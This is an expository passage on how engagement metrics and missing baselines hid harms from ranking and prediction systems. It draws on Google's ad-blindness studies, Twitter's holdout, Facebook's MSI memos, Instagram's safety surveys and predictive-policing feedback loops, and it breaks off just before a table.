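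The overall averages also made the damage look tiny. People in the treatment group averaged 4.500 active days and those in the control group 4.515, a difference of a third of one percent. Most people saw little change in the top three results, the ones they usually look at. So the researchers used human assessors' ratings to pick out about 450 queries for which the new ranking was much worse. They followed 5,134 people in the treatment group who first typed one of these queries after the third week, and a similar number in the control group.

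Among these people, daily sessions fell by 5% within a few days and by 20% at the worst point. They also stopped trusting the search engine with difficult questions. Navigational queries, which only look for a known website, rose from about 40% of their searches to as much as 64%. The researchers found this group because they knew that quality had dropped and paid people to judge where. A company that believed it was testing an improvement would have had less reason to look for such a group.

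### How Google measured ad blindness

Some harms build up too slowly for a two-week test to detect. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which researchers at Google call ads blindness, and people who see good ones become more willing to click. In an invented example, a search engine adds more ads and ad clicks rise by 10% at once, but over three months people become 15% less willing to click. Clicks end up at 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of their original level, a loss of 6.5%, although a short test would show a gain.

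Running the same test for three months does not solve the problem, because the immediate effect of extra ads changes with the season and with other updates to the system, and can change by more than the size of the learning effect. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report that correcting for this with statistical models was basically impossible, so they redesigned the experiment.

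Their first design adds a period after the test in which both groups see identical pages. Any remaining difference in how readily the groups click must come from what they saw earlier. But researchers learn nothing until the test is over.

The second design gives results along the way. One group sees the extra ads every day for months. Each day, the researchers also draw a fresh random sample of people who normally see the usual ads, and show them the extra ads for that day only. On any given day both groups see the same kind of page but have different histories, so a gap in clicking reflects learning. (Google tracked browsers through cookies, small files that identify a returning visitor, so the units were cookies and not people.)

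Hohnhold and colleagues plotted how ten changes to the number or ranking of ads affected people's willingness to click. In each case, willingness changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new stable level. Their conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages the ads linked to.

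Google acted on the findings. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of search ads on phones by about half over two years, which the researchers report benefited both users and the business. They conclude that short tests might suggest that more ads bring in more money, but that this is wrong over the long run.

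People who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, so the results might reflect who stayed in the study. The researchers reply that this would not explain why ad quality predicted the changes so well, and they ran other checks, such as whether larger changes had larger effects. A more serious limitation is that each study took about three months, so even Google had only a few to use in building a model to predict long-run effects from short tests. The studies also could not capture how advertisers responded, because they randomised users.

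Before these experiments, Google had no baseline for separating what users had learned from the effect of what they saw that day. It had a strong reason to build one because it loses money when users ignore ads. If people lose sleep to a feed but keep watching, the company loses no revenue, so it lacks this financial reason to run a similar study.

It is unclear how many products have hidden reversals of this kind. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment at Microsoft in which a significant effect in one direction became significant in the other as users got used to a feature. People's sensitivity to ads also seems to differ between products and measures. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension and found that hiding 82% of ads increased time on the platform by only 6%.

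Facebook has also kept a random 0.5% of its users free of ads since 2013, as part of its testing platform's holdout. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis recounts that he and his colleagues found this group by chance. In 2022 they surveyed more than 53,000 people with and without ads, using choices with real incentives to measure how much Facebook was worth to them. The two groups' valuations did not differ significantly, which is evidence against large harm from ads, at least as users themselves value the service. This is one of the few long-running comparisons that measured something closer to benefit than clicks, and the holdout had existed for nine years before researchers asked its members how much they valued Facebook.

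### Twitter's holdout

Twitter originally showed people the posts of accounts they followed, newest first. In 2016 it introduced a timeline ranked by machine learning, which also included some posts from other accounts. Twitter kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological timeline, and this holdout group included nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared the group with a sample of 4% of the other accounts.

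They measured how much the ranking increased the audience of a set of tweets:

amplification = (share of treatment group reached ÷ share of holdout reached) − 1.

A tweet counts as reaching a user if at least half of it stays on the screen for half a second. An amplification of 0% means that the tweets reach the same share of people with the ranked timeline as without it, and 100% means that they reach twice as large a share of people with it as without it.

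The researchers examined tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than the largest mainstream party of the left. The difference was not significant in the seventh, Germany. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief.

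When the researchers looked at politicians one by one, they found no significant association between a politician's party and how much the ranking amplified them. This result and the difference between parties can both be true because audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and each politician reaches 100 different people without ranking and 200 with it (invented figures). If one party's politicians still reach separate audiences with ranking, the party's reach goes from 200 people to 400. If the other party's politicians now share 100 readers, its reach goes from 200 to 300. Every politician's amplification is 100%, but the parties' figures are 100% and 50%, a difference that an analyst looking only at individuals would miss.

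Huszár and colleagues left the cause open. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) later questioned whether the algorithm favoured right-leaning accounts for their politics. Its results fit better with the explanation that these accounts posted more agitating content or received attention from the platform's owner, both of which were associated with more exposure. If agitating content was the cause, the political skew was a by-product of ranking for engagement, which is much closer to metric exploitation than a preference for one party would be.

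The holdout could not show what Twitter would have been like without ranking, because people with ranked timelines wrote and shared much of what people in the holdout read. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge this interference. Their intuition is that it made the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the true effect, but they do not estimate by how much.

The comparison had two further weaknesses. People in the treatment group could switch personalisation off, which probably diluted the measured difference between the groups. The treatment also changed over the years, partly because Twitter used earlier comparisons with the holdout to improve its ranking.

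Baselines of this quality are rare. Twitter had one from 2016, but the analysis of political bias in its feed used data from 2020 and appeared in October 2021. People had argued publicly about such bias for years, and outsiders had no measurement that could settle the question. Even with the baseline, someone with access had to match thousands of accounts to parties and make the comparison.

### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

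In 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began a joint research project with academics on the platforms' role in that year's US election. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academic authors had the final say over what they published.

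In one of the experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen, consenting users a chronological feed in place of the ordinary one from 24 September to 23 December (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). People with the ordinary feed spent 73% more time a day on the platforms than the average US user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than the ordinary group.

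The chronological feed also increased content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook, about 2.6% of the average feed, by 68.8% and decreased uncivil posts by 43%. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The increase in untrustworthy content seemed to favour Facebook's algorithm, since the ordinary feed contained less of it than a feed with no ranking.

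Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Meta had altered the ordinary feed during the experiment. The company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and the published study did not report them. In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views around the election. They argue that the changes may explain much of the ordinary feed's apparent advantage. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Facebook returned to its previous algorithm in March 2021.

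By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for some of the ordinary feed's advantage, but not all of it. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one, or 0.591 times as large. If the emergency changes reduced the ordinary feed's share by 24% throughout the study and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary feed without them would have had 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 times the chronological share, or 22% lower. If the changes applied only from election day, 3 November, they covered 51 of the 91 days, and the share would have been about 32% lower. These figures are only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

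The 24% is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues compared periods before and after the election, with no control group, while the news was changing fast. They note that election misinformation may have surged, in which case the 24% understates the effect of the emergency changes.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that readers should not extend the results to other periods. They stood by their conclusions and pointed out that they had written in the original paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta told *Science*, which had published the study, that the company had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

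Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, decided against a correction. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, he wanted people who cited the paper before the 2024 election to know about the concerns, and the journal ran an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (2024).

The random assignment remains sound, because both groups used Facebook during the same weeks. The dispute is about what the control group represents. Testing whether Facebook's feed spread misinformation in a normal month requires a baseline from a normal month, which this experiment did not have. Outside researchers could not easily correct for this. Bagchi and colleagues point out that although academics registered the experiment in advance, platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, and the timing and exact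 effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. They warn that a company could improve its algorithm when it knows researchers are watching, though they present no evidence that Meta made these changes for that reason.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, said that three months may have been too short to change attitudes, or that the platforms had already been around too long for a brief change to matter. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports another experiment from the project, which removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election and likewise detected no effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

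Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. This study and the Facebook study differ in platform, year and algorithm, so neither result refutes the other, but the null result from Facebook in 2020 cannot be generalized to all ranked feeds.

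All these experiments changed some individuals' feeds while everyone around them kept their usual feeds. Reviewers of the evidence often favor such trials over observational studies, and conclude from their small or conflicting results that people worry too much about social media. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that the trials rest on assumptions that easily fail when the question is about society as a whole.

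## Internal documents from Facebook and Instagram

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in almost everyone's feed at once, so publishers and political parties had to adapt, as did readers. Its staff studied the results for years. Many of their memos became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawsuits have since made more documents public.

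### How Facebook set the points

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on the leaked documents, reports that teams studied the decline but never worked out the cause. They suspected that professional video was crowding out friends' posts and feared that people might eventually leave.

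Facebook responded with a metric it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 about choosing the metric's weights in little more than a month. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, with roughly five or more distinct words, was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

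Facebook did some careful work to set the weights. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes and others extra comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore reflected what kept people posting as well as what they said they valued. But Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. "Happy birthday to my favourite aunt" and "You should be ashamed of yourself" both have six words, so either could earn 30 points.

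When Facebook began weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes in 2017, at least one employee warned of a similar problem, a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The employee had no measurements to support this prediction, and Facebook kept the weighting.

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced the new ranking, which would predict which posts people might want to discuss with friends and show those posts higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. A spokeswoman later told Metz that Facebook had tested three strengths of the new scale on some users before launch. The leaked record contains no sign that anyone at this stage had seen the harm that followed.

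### Why provocation earned more points

Suppose 1,000 people see a friend's holiday photo, and another 1,000 see an article that insults half its readers.

| Per 1,000 viewers (fictional) | Likes | Reactions | Plain reshares | Significant comments | All interactions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 60 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 67 | 120 |
| Insulting article | 20 | 11 | 5 | 10 | 46 | 400 |

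Fewer people respond to the article than to the photo, but the article earns more than three times as many points, mainly because people argue in the comments. If every interaction with the article were between strangers, the multiplier for strangers would cut its 400 points to 120, the same as the photo's. But people who argue under a friend's reshare of the article are arguing with a friend, so their comments presumably count in full.

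The ranking also favored posts that the algorithm predicted people further down the chain of reshares would share or comment on. Facebook's data scientists called this part of the algorithm "downstream MSI". Suppose each reshare brings 100 more viewers, who respond as the first ones did. Each view of the photo then leads to 0.2 further views, and each view of the article to 0.5. Over the whole chain, this multiplies the photo's points by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 and the article's by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. The photo is now worth 0.15 points per original viewer and the article 0.80, so the article scores 5.3 times as much as the photo, up from 3.3 times.

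Publishers could see which of their posts spread. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting attention. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

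Publishers respond to that pressure by writing more provocative posts. The feed then has more of these posts to show, and the comments they attract become part of the ranking model's training data, which completes a feedback loop. An ordinary A/B test would mostly miss this effect because the publishers' posts reach users in both the test and control groups.

### Two years of warnings

The first problem staff found, in April 2018, was that reliance on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it used a more balanced mix of MSI and video.

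That summer, data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had gone down, so by then some people at the company had probably seen a problem. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a survey of a 2018 ranking holdout, so staff apparently had a comparison group for at least some of the changes.

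Tests in August 2018 were more encouraging, showing that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. One memo also reported a benefit to readers, who considered posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a November 2019 note that lists time spent looking at the feed among the metrics that rose. The two accounts may refer to different measures or periods, but in both the change looked like a success by the company's main metrics.

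Peretti's complaint came a few months later. He had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's researchers took his anecdote seriously and made their own measurements within weeks. A November memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed, and to 13 other popular publishers and domains, got more clicks when they had more negative comments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a shocking story might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking.

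On 1 April 2019, two researchers reported what European political parties had told Facebook. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

These parties were explaining their own bad behaviour, so they had a motive to blame Facebook. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That figure doesn't settle whether the ranking change was responsible, because the period began before the change and during a political crisis. Facebook's staff therefore had consistent testimony about political harm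 but no measurement of how much the ranking had contributed to it.

Facebook got a better measurement by changing the algorithm. Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for posts on civic and health topics helped limit the spread of false content, and the company made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other topics. According to her April memo, he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had measured the problem and found a fix, and Zuckerberg, who had the final say, had been briefed on it but put engagement ahead of a wider launch.

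In September 2020 Facebook also announced that it would cut the weight of the angry reaction, already reduced to 1.5 points, to zero. By then its data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that after the change users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. But angry reactions were probably never the main way provocative posts gained reach. The Cato Institute points out that the angry reaction was the least used of the emoji, and that people chose "Love" about 25 to 30 times as often. In the invented example above, comments account for 300 of the insulting article's 400 points.

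In August 2021, more than three years after the first surveys, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

### Hidden harm or unwelcome news

Surveys showed within months that feeds had become worse, so the delay in recognising this had little to do with the harm being spread thinly across many people. The effect on politics was harder to detect, because a nastier political campaign affects everybody slightly, including people who never open Facebook.

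Rising averages mattered more, because anyone who wanted to keep the change could point to them. The November 2019 note described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics". The company's researchers still knew about the problems from surveys, a list of affected publishers and interviews with political parties.

The missing baseline was a serious obstacle until the tests of downstream MSI, and Facebook's main public defence relies on it. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," the spokesman Andy Stone said, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for many decades. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it does not refute the staff memos' narrower claim that the ranking rewarded worse posts about politics and news. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding that claim when he said that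 people will exploit any optimisation in some ways, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce the damage.

That team could propose changes but not launch them, which fits the condition that warnings come from outside the deciding team. This may explain part of the year-long delay between the first proposal to limit long chains of reshares, in April 2019, and the partial fix. But the warning had reached the chief executive by April 2020, so the team's distance from the decision no longer explains the outcome.

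Incentives explain more of what happened after that, and perhaps some of what happened before. When MSI reduced Facebook's daily users in India, the company changed its approach in 11 countries within about five months. But after surveys showed that people disliked their feeds, it took almost two years to make a fix, which covered only some topics. The comparison isn't perfect, since adding video is easier than deciding which political posts are harmful. But the loss of users in India lowered a metric the company already wanted to raise, while a decline in the quality of political posts didn't show up in any such metric.

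The condition Zuckerberg set also made a wider repair difficult. He may have thought he was protecting valuable conversations, but he was judging the repair by the metric it was supposed to correct. A fix that reduces angry arguments removes comments that earn points, so it will tend to lower MSI even if every reader is better off. For example, if a feed replaces the insulting article with the holiday photo, points per 1,000 viewers drop from 400 to 120.

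Facebook did make some sacrifices. Zuckerberg accepted a fall in time spent when he launched MSI, and the company reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts. Managers may also have overestimated how much other fixes would reduce engagement, as the result for the angry reaction suggests. In written answers to the Senate in 2021, Facebook stated that if changes increased both engagement and problematic content, "we would not consider that organization successful". Facebook was describing how it judged its teams, and did not say how much engagement it would give up to undo an existing problem.

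### Instagram: a share of views and a share of people

Instagram had good survey data on its users' bad experiences. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that 51% of people surveyed had a negative experience on Instagram in any given week. Only 1% of those people reported the offending content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down.

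For a million users, those percentages mean 510,000 people with a bad experience, 5,100 reports and 102 removals, so a manager who counted reports would see only one in every hundred bad experiences.

Meta usually describes the safety of its platforms with a different number, called prevalence. It is the share of all content views that are views of harmful content, as the company defines it. Assume for illustration that 5 in every 10,000 views on Instagram are of bullying posts, a prevalence of 0.05%. A teenager who sees 200 posts a day sees 1,400 a week. If bullying posts appear at random, the chance of avoiding all of them is

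0.9995¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50,

so half of such teenagers see at least one in a week. The company can say truthfully that 99.95% of views are free of bullying, and a parent can say just as truthfully that bullying reaches half the teenagers on the app every week.

Prevalence also doesn't show who is affected. In the same example, the average teenager sees 0.7 bullying posts a week. The prevalence would still be 0.05% if 2% of teenagers saw all of the bullying posts, 35 a week each, and the rest saw none.

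A third difference is that the two measures cover different events. Bejar recalled that before 2015, well over 90% of the problems people reported on Facebook did not technically break its rules. In half of the cases that teenagers called most intense, the content looked harmless to an outside observer. An unwanted sexual message arrives in private, so counting views of rule-breaking posts could easily miss it. Asking people about such experiences works much better than counting views.

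The Record reports that the survey, known inside the company as BEEF ("Bad Emotional Experience Feedback"), covered roughly 238,000 users. Its first results indicated that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. The research team later revised this to 13%. A correction that large shows how much such figures depend on wording and method, and people remember the past week imperfectly. But even if the true figure were half the corrected one, about one in 15 of these children would have received an unwanted sexual advance in a week.

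Stone replied to Bejar that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions are different types of data and do not conflict, according to The Hill's *Former Meta staffer's allegations renew calls for kids online safety bill*. The arithmetic above supports him on that point. Stone also said that such surveys had led to features like warnings on potentially hurtful comments. Bejar objected that executives answered questions about people's distress with a number that could not measure it. He testified that metrics at Meta determine priorities and even the size of departments, so the choice of metric affects what staff try to fix.

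On 5 October 2021 Bejar emailed the survey results to Zuckerberg and other senior leaders. By his account, Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's second-in-command, expressed sympathy, Mosseri asked for a meeting, and Zuckerberg never replied. Two years later, as far as Bejar could determine, a teenager still could not flag an Instagram conversation as an unwanted sexual advance. Researchers had measured this harm and Bejar had sent the results to senior leaders, so neither a missing measurement nor a misleading average can explain the inaction after that date.

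Bejar's testimony points to forgetting, a cause that none of the four conditions covers. His earlier team had built a tool that asked teenagers what was happening and how they felt, then offered help. At first 11% of users aged 13 and 14 completed its questions, and by the end 82% did. When he came back in 2019, almost all of that work was gone, and nobody on Instagram's well-being team knew about it.

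### The deactivation study

In 2020 Meta began a project, code-named Mercury, in which its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happens when people stop using Facebook. This was the kind of baseline that Meta's arguments about mental health lacked. The results became known in November 2025 through a court filing by lawyers for US school districts. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

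The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and attributed the results to the "existing media narrative" about the company. An unnamed researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee compared silence about the findings to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

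Stone said Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed. Fast Company reports that he pointed to "expectation effects", meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. This is a real weakness, because people in a deactivation study know that they have quit, and random assignment does not remove that knowledge. A week is also short, and the study tested the whole product, so it could not show whether ranking for engagement was responsible.

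However, participants' expectations are a reason to run a better study. Researchers could ask participants beforehand what they expect and compare those who expect an effect with those who don't, or change the feed without telling people which version they have. If the filing is right that Meta called off further work, the company gave up a chance to test its objection, and the baseline was missing partly because Meta chose not to complete it. But the plaintiffs selected the quotations in the filing, and the underlying documents were not public in November 2025.

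### What the trials of 2026 added

A lawsuit brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Bejar told the jury that executives knew of "significant harms" to young people and repeatedly failed to make changes with a measurable effect (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026, *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram*). Meta denied wrongdoing and said it had continuously improved its protections.

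A former Meta data scientist testified that the company rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of the effect on core metrics (Stanciuc, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, 2026). The decision closely resembles the one on downstream MSI, although this is one witness's account. Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, objected in court to the emphasis on how few people used the reminder (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*, 2026).

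The case settled before the jury could decide who was right. On 26 August, about a week into the trial, state attorneys general announced that Meta would pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta also agreed to limit children's daily time on the apps and stop notifications during school hours. The deal came before Zuckerberg was due to testify, so he was not cross-examined in that trial about how he had weighed engagement against harm.

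Other trials have dealt with different questions. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports a verdict that Meta lied wilfully on 26 occasions about subjects including privacy, hate speech and misinformation. A finding that Meta lied about a harm does not establish how much of that harm its ranking caused.

Leaks have similar gaps. The Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* notes that press coverage of 19 leaked Meta studies on teenagers' health was not comprehensive, and that several academic studies found little evidence linking social media use to mental health problems. Cameron and colleagues published parts of a series of notes on MSI but withheld two because they contained sensitive information. They also describe a May 2018 presentation in which an employee questioned whether ranking was good at all. Other employees disagreed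 in the comments. A single memo can therefore show that an employee held a view without showing that the company accepted it. Even the account of Zuckerberg's refusal in 2020 comes from Stepanov's summary of a meeting.

Such records also leave out most warnings that managers heeded or that proved false. Without those warnings, nobody can calculate how often Facebook overruled its researchers, or judge whether a reasonable manager in 2018 could have distinguished Peretti's complaint from the many others that publishers were making about lost traffic.

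Internal research may become scarcer. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* describes a senior Meta analyst who told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research, because a famous leak had shown him how people would misrepresent it. Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies* reports that a former safety executive testified in the same state's case that Meta's definition of "problematic use" suffers from a lack of data. A company that expects its studies to be used in court has a reason to run fewer of them, which would leave more of the measuring to outsiders who audit feeds without its help.

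## Audits by outsiders

People outside a company can usually see what its system shows users, but not the system's logs or the results of the company's experiments. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes how researchers audit a recommendation system without that data. They choose a type of user to imitate, have bots or people act that way on the platform, record the recommendations, and infer from them how the system behaves. An auditor also needs a baseline to compare the recommendations with.

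### A health survey against police records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. Recorded crime is a poor proxy metric for crime when the police record mainly what their own patrols find. The Markup (2021) reports that few outsiders have tested such software, because the vendors have not released their raw data. But PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, had published its algorithm, and Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran it on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California (*To predict and serve?*, 2016).

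"To Predict and Serve?" based its baseline on a national public health survey of drug use. It combined the survey with a synthetic population matching Oakland's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid over the city. People may lie in such a survey, but they have much more reason to hide drug use from the police.

In the police records, neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents are largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside them. The survey estimates showed fairly even drug use across the city. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm for every day of 2011, it mostly flagged places that the police records already over-represented. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates.

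A police department could not have discovered this by checking the forecasts against its own records. Patrols find crimes where the software sends them, so the records tend to confirm the forecasts. To simulate this, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the places it had already targeted.

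Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum answered them in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She and Isaac chose drug crime because surveys offer an independent measure of it. About 65% of the incidents in their data involved possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. She added that the simulated feedback loop does not depend on the survey map being right.

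These are good answers, but the study doesn't show how biased the records are for crimes that victims usually report themselves, such as car theft. It also used no forecasts from a real deployment, so it shows how the software could do harm but doesn't measure how much harm it did.

### How patrols create the records that justify them

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop using an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other neighbourhood go unrecorded that day.

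Suppose crime is equally common in both places, the officer finds one crime on every patrol, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first five days might go like this.

| Day | Records at the start (A, B) | Chance of patrolling A | Officer patrols | Records at the end (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | A | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 67% | A | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 75% | A | 4, 1 |
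| 4 | 4, 1 | 80% | B | 4, 2 |
| 5 | 4, 2 | 67% | A | 5, 2 |

Recorded crime is now two and a half times as high in A as in B, so the officer has a 71% chance of going to A the next day. Such runs are common. The first three patrols all go to the same neighbourhood half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the officer tossed a coin each morning.

The share of patrols going to A eventually settles, but not necessarily near 50%. Ensign and colleagues cite a theorem that gives the distribution of this long-run share. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share is equally likely. With more balls, the outcome depends largely on the starting records. The busiest part of Oakland had 609 past incidents and a randomly chosen part had 7. If crime were equal in both, the busiest part would get about 99% of patrols indefinitely.

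If the crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols that the urn model assigns to the neighbourhood with more crime approaches 100%, but it can do so very slowly. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. By a rough calculation that ignores chance and starts with one record in each place, the police would have to record about 3.5 billion crimes in the safer neighbourhood before the other one received 90% of patrols. For rates this close, the starting records and early luck matter far more than the difference in crime.

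The process speeds up when crime rates differ more and when the software forgets old records, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days in Oakland with Lum and Isaac's data, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They paired the busiest area with the second busiest in one simulation and with a randomly chosen area in the other. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the busiest area in the first simulation and 61.0% in the second. In both, the urn model moved towards sending every patrol to the busiest area.

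Reports from residents help a lot, because people report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. If these reports get the same weight as crimes that officers discover, the paper's formula gives long-run shares of about 60% and 66%, instead of 100%. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. But in the paper's simulations of PredPol, the software remained vulnerable to the loop even with many reports from residents.

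Ensign and colleagues also found a repair that changes only the software's input. Police should discard a larger share of the discovered crimes from neighbourhoods that patrols were more likely to visit. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in neighbourhood A and 10 in B, and finds a crime every second day in each. That makes 45 records from A and 5 from B. Discarding 90% of the first and 10% of the second leaves 4.5 of each, which correctly shows equal crime rates. But if officers make arrests more readily in one neighbourhood than in the other, the repaired software will still treat that difference as a difference in crime.

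### What Twitter users wanted to see

Twitter's own holdout had shown how far ranking spread politicians' tweets, and its internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed. Neither measured whether people wanted the tweets it picked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveying 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

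The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread among the chronological tweets.

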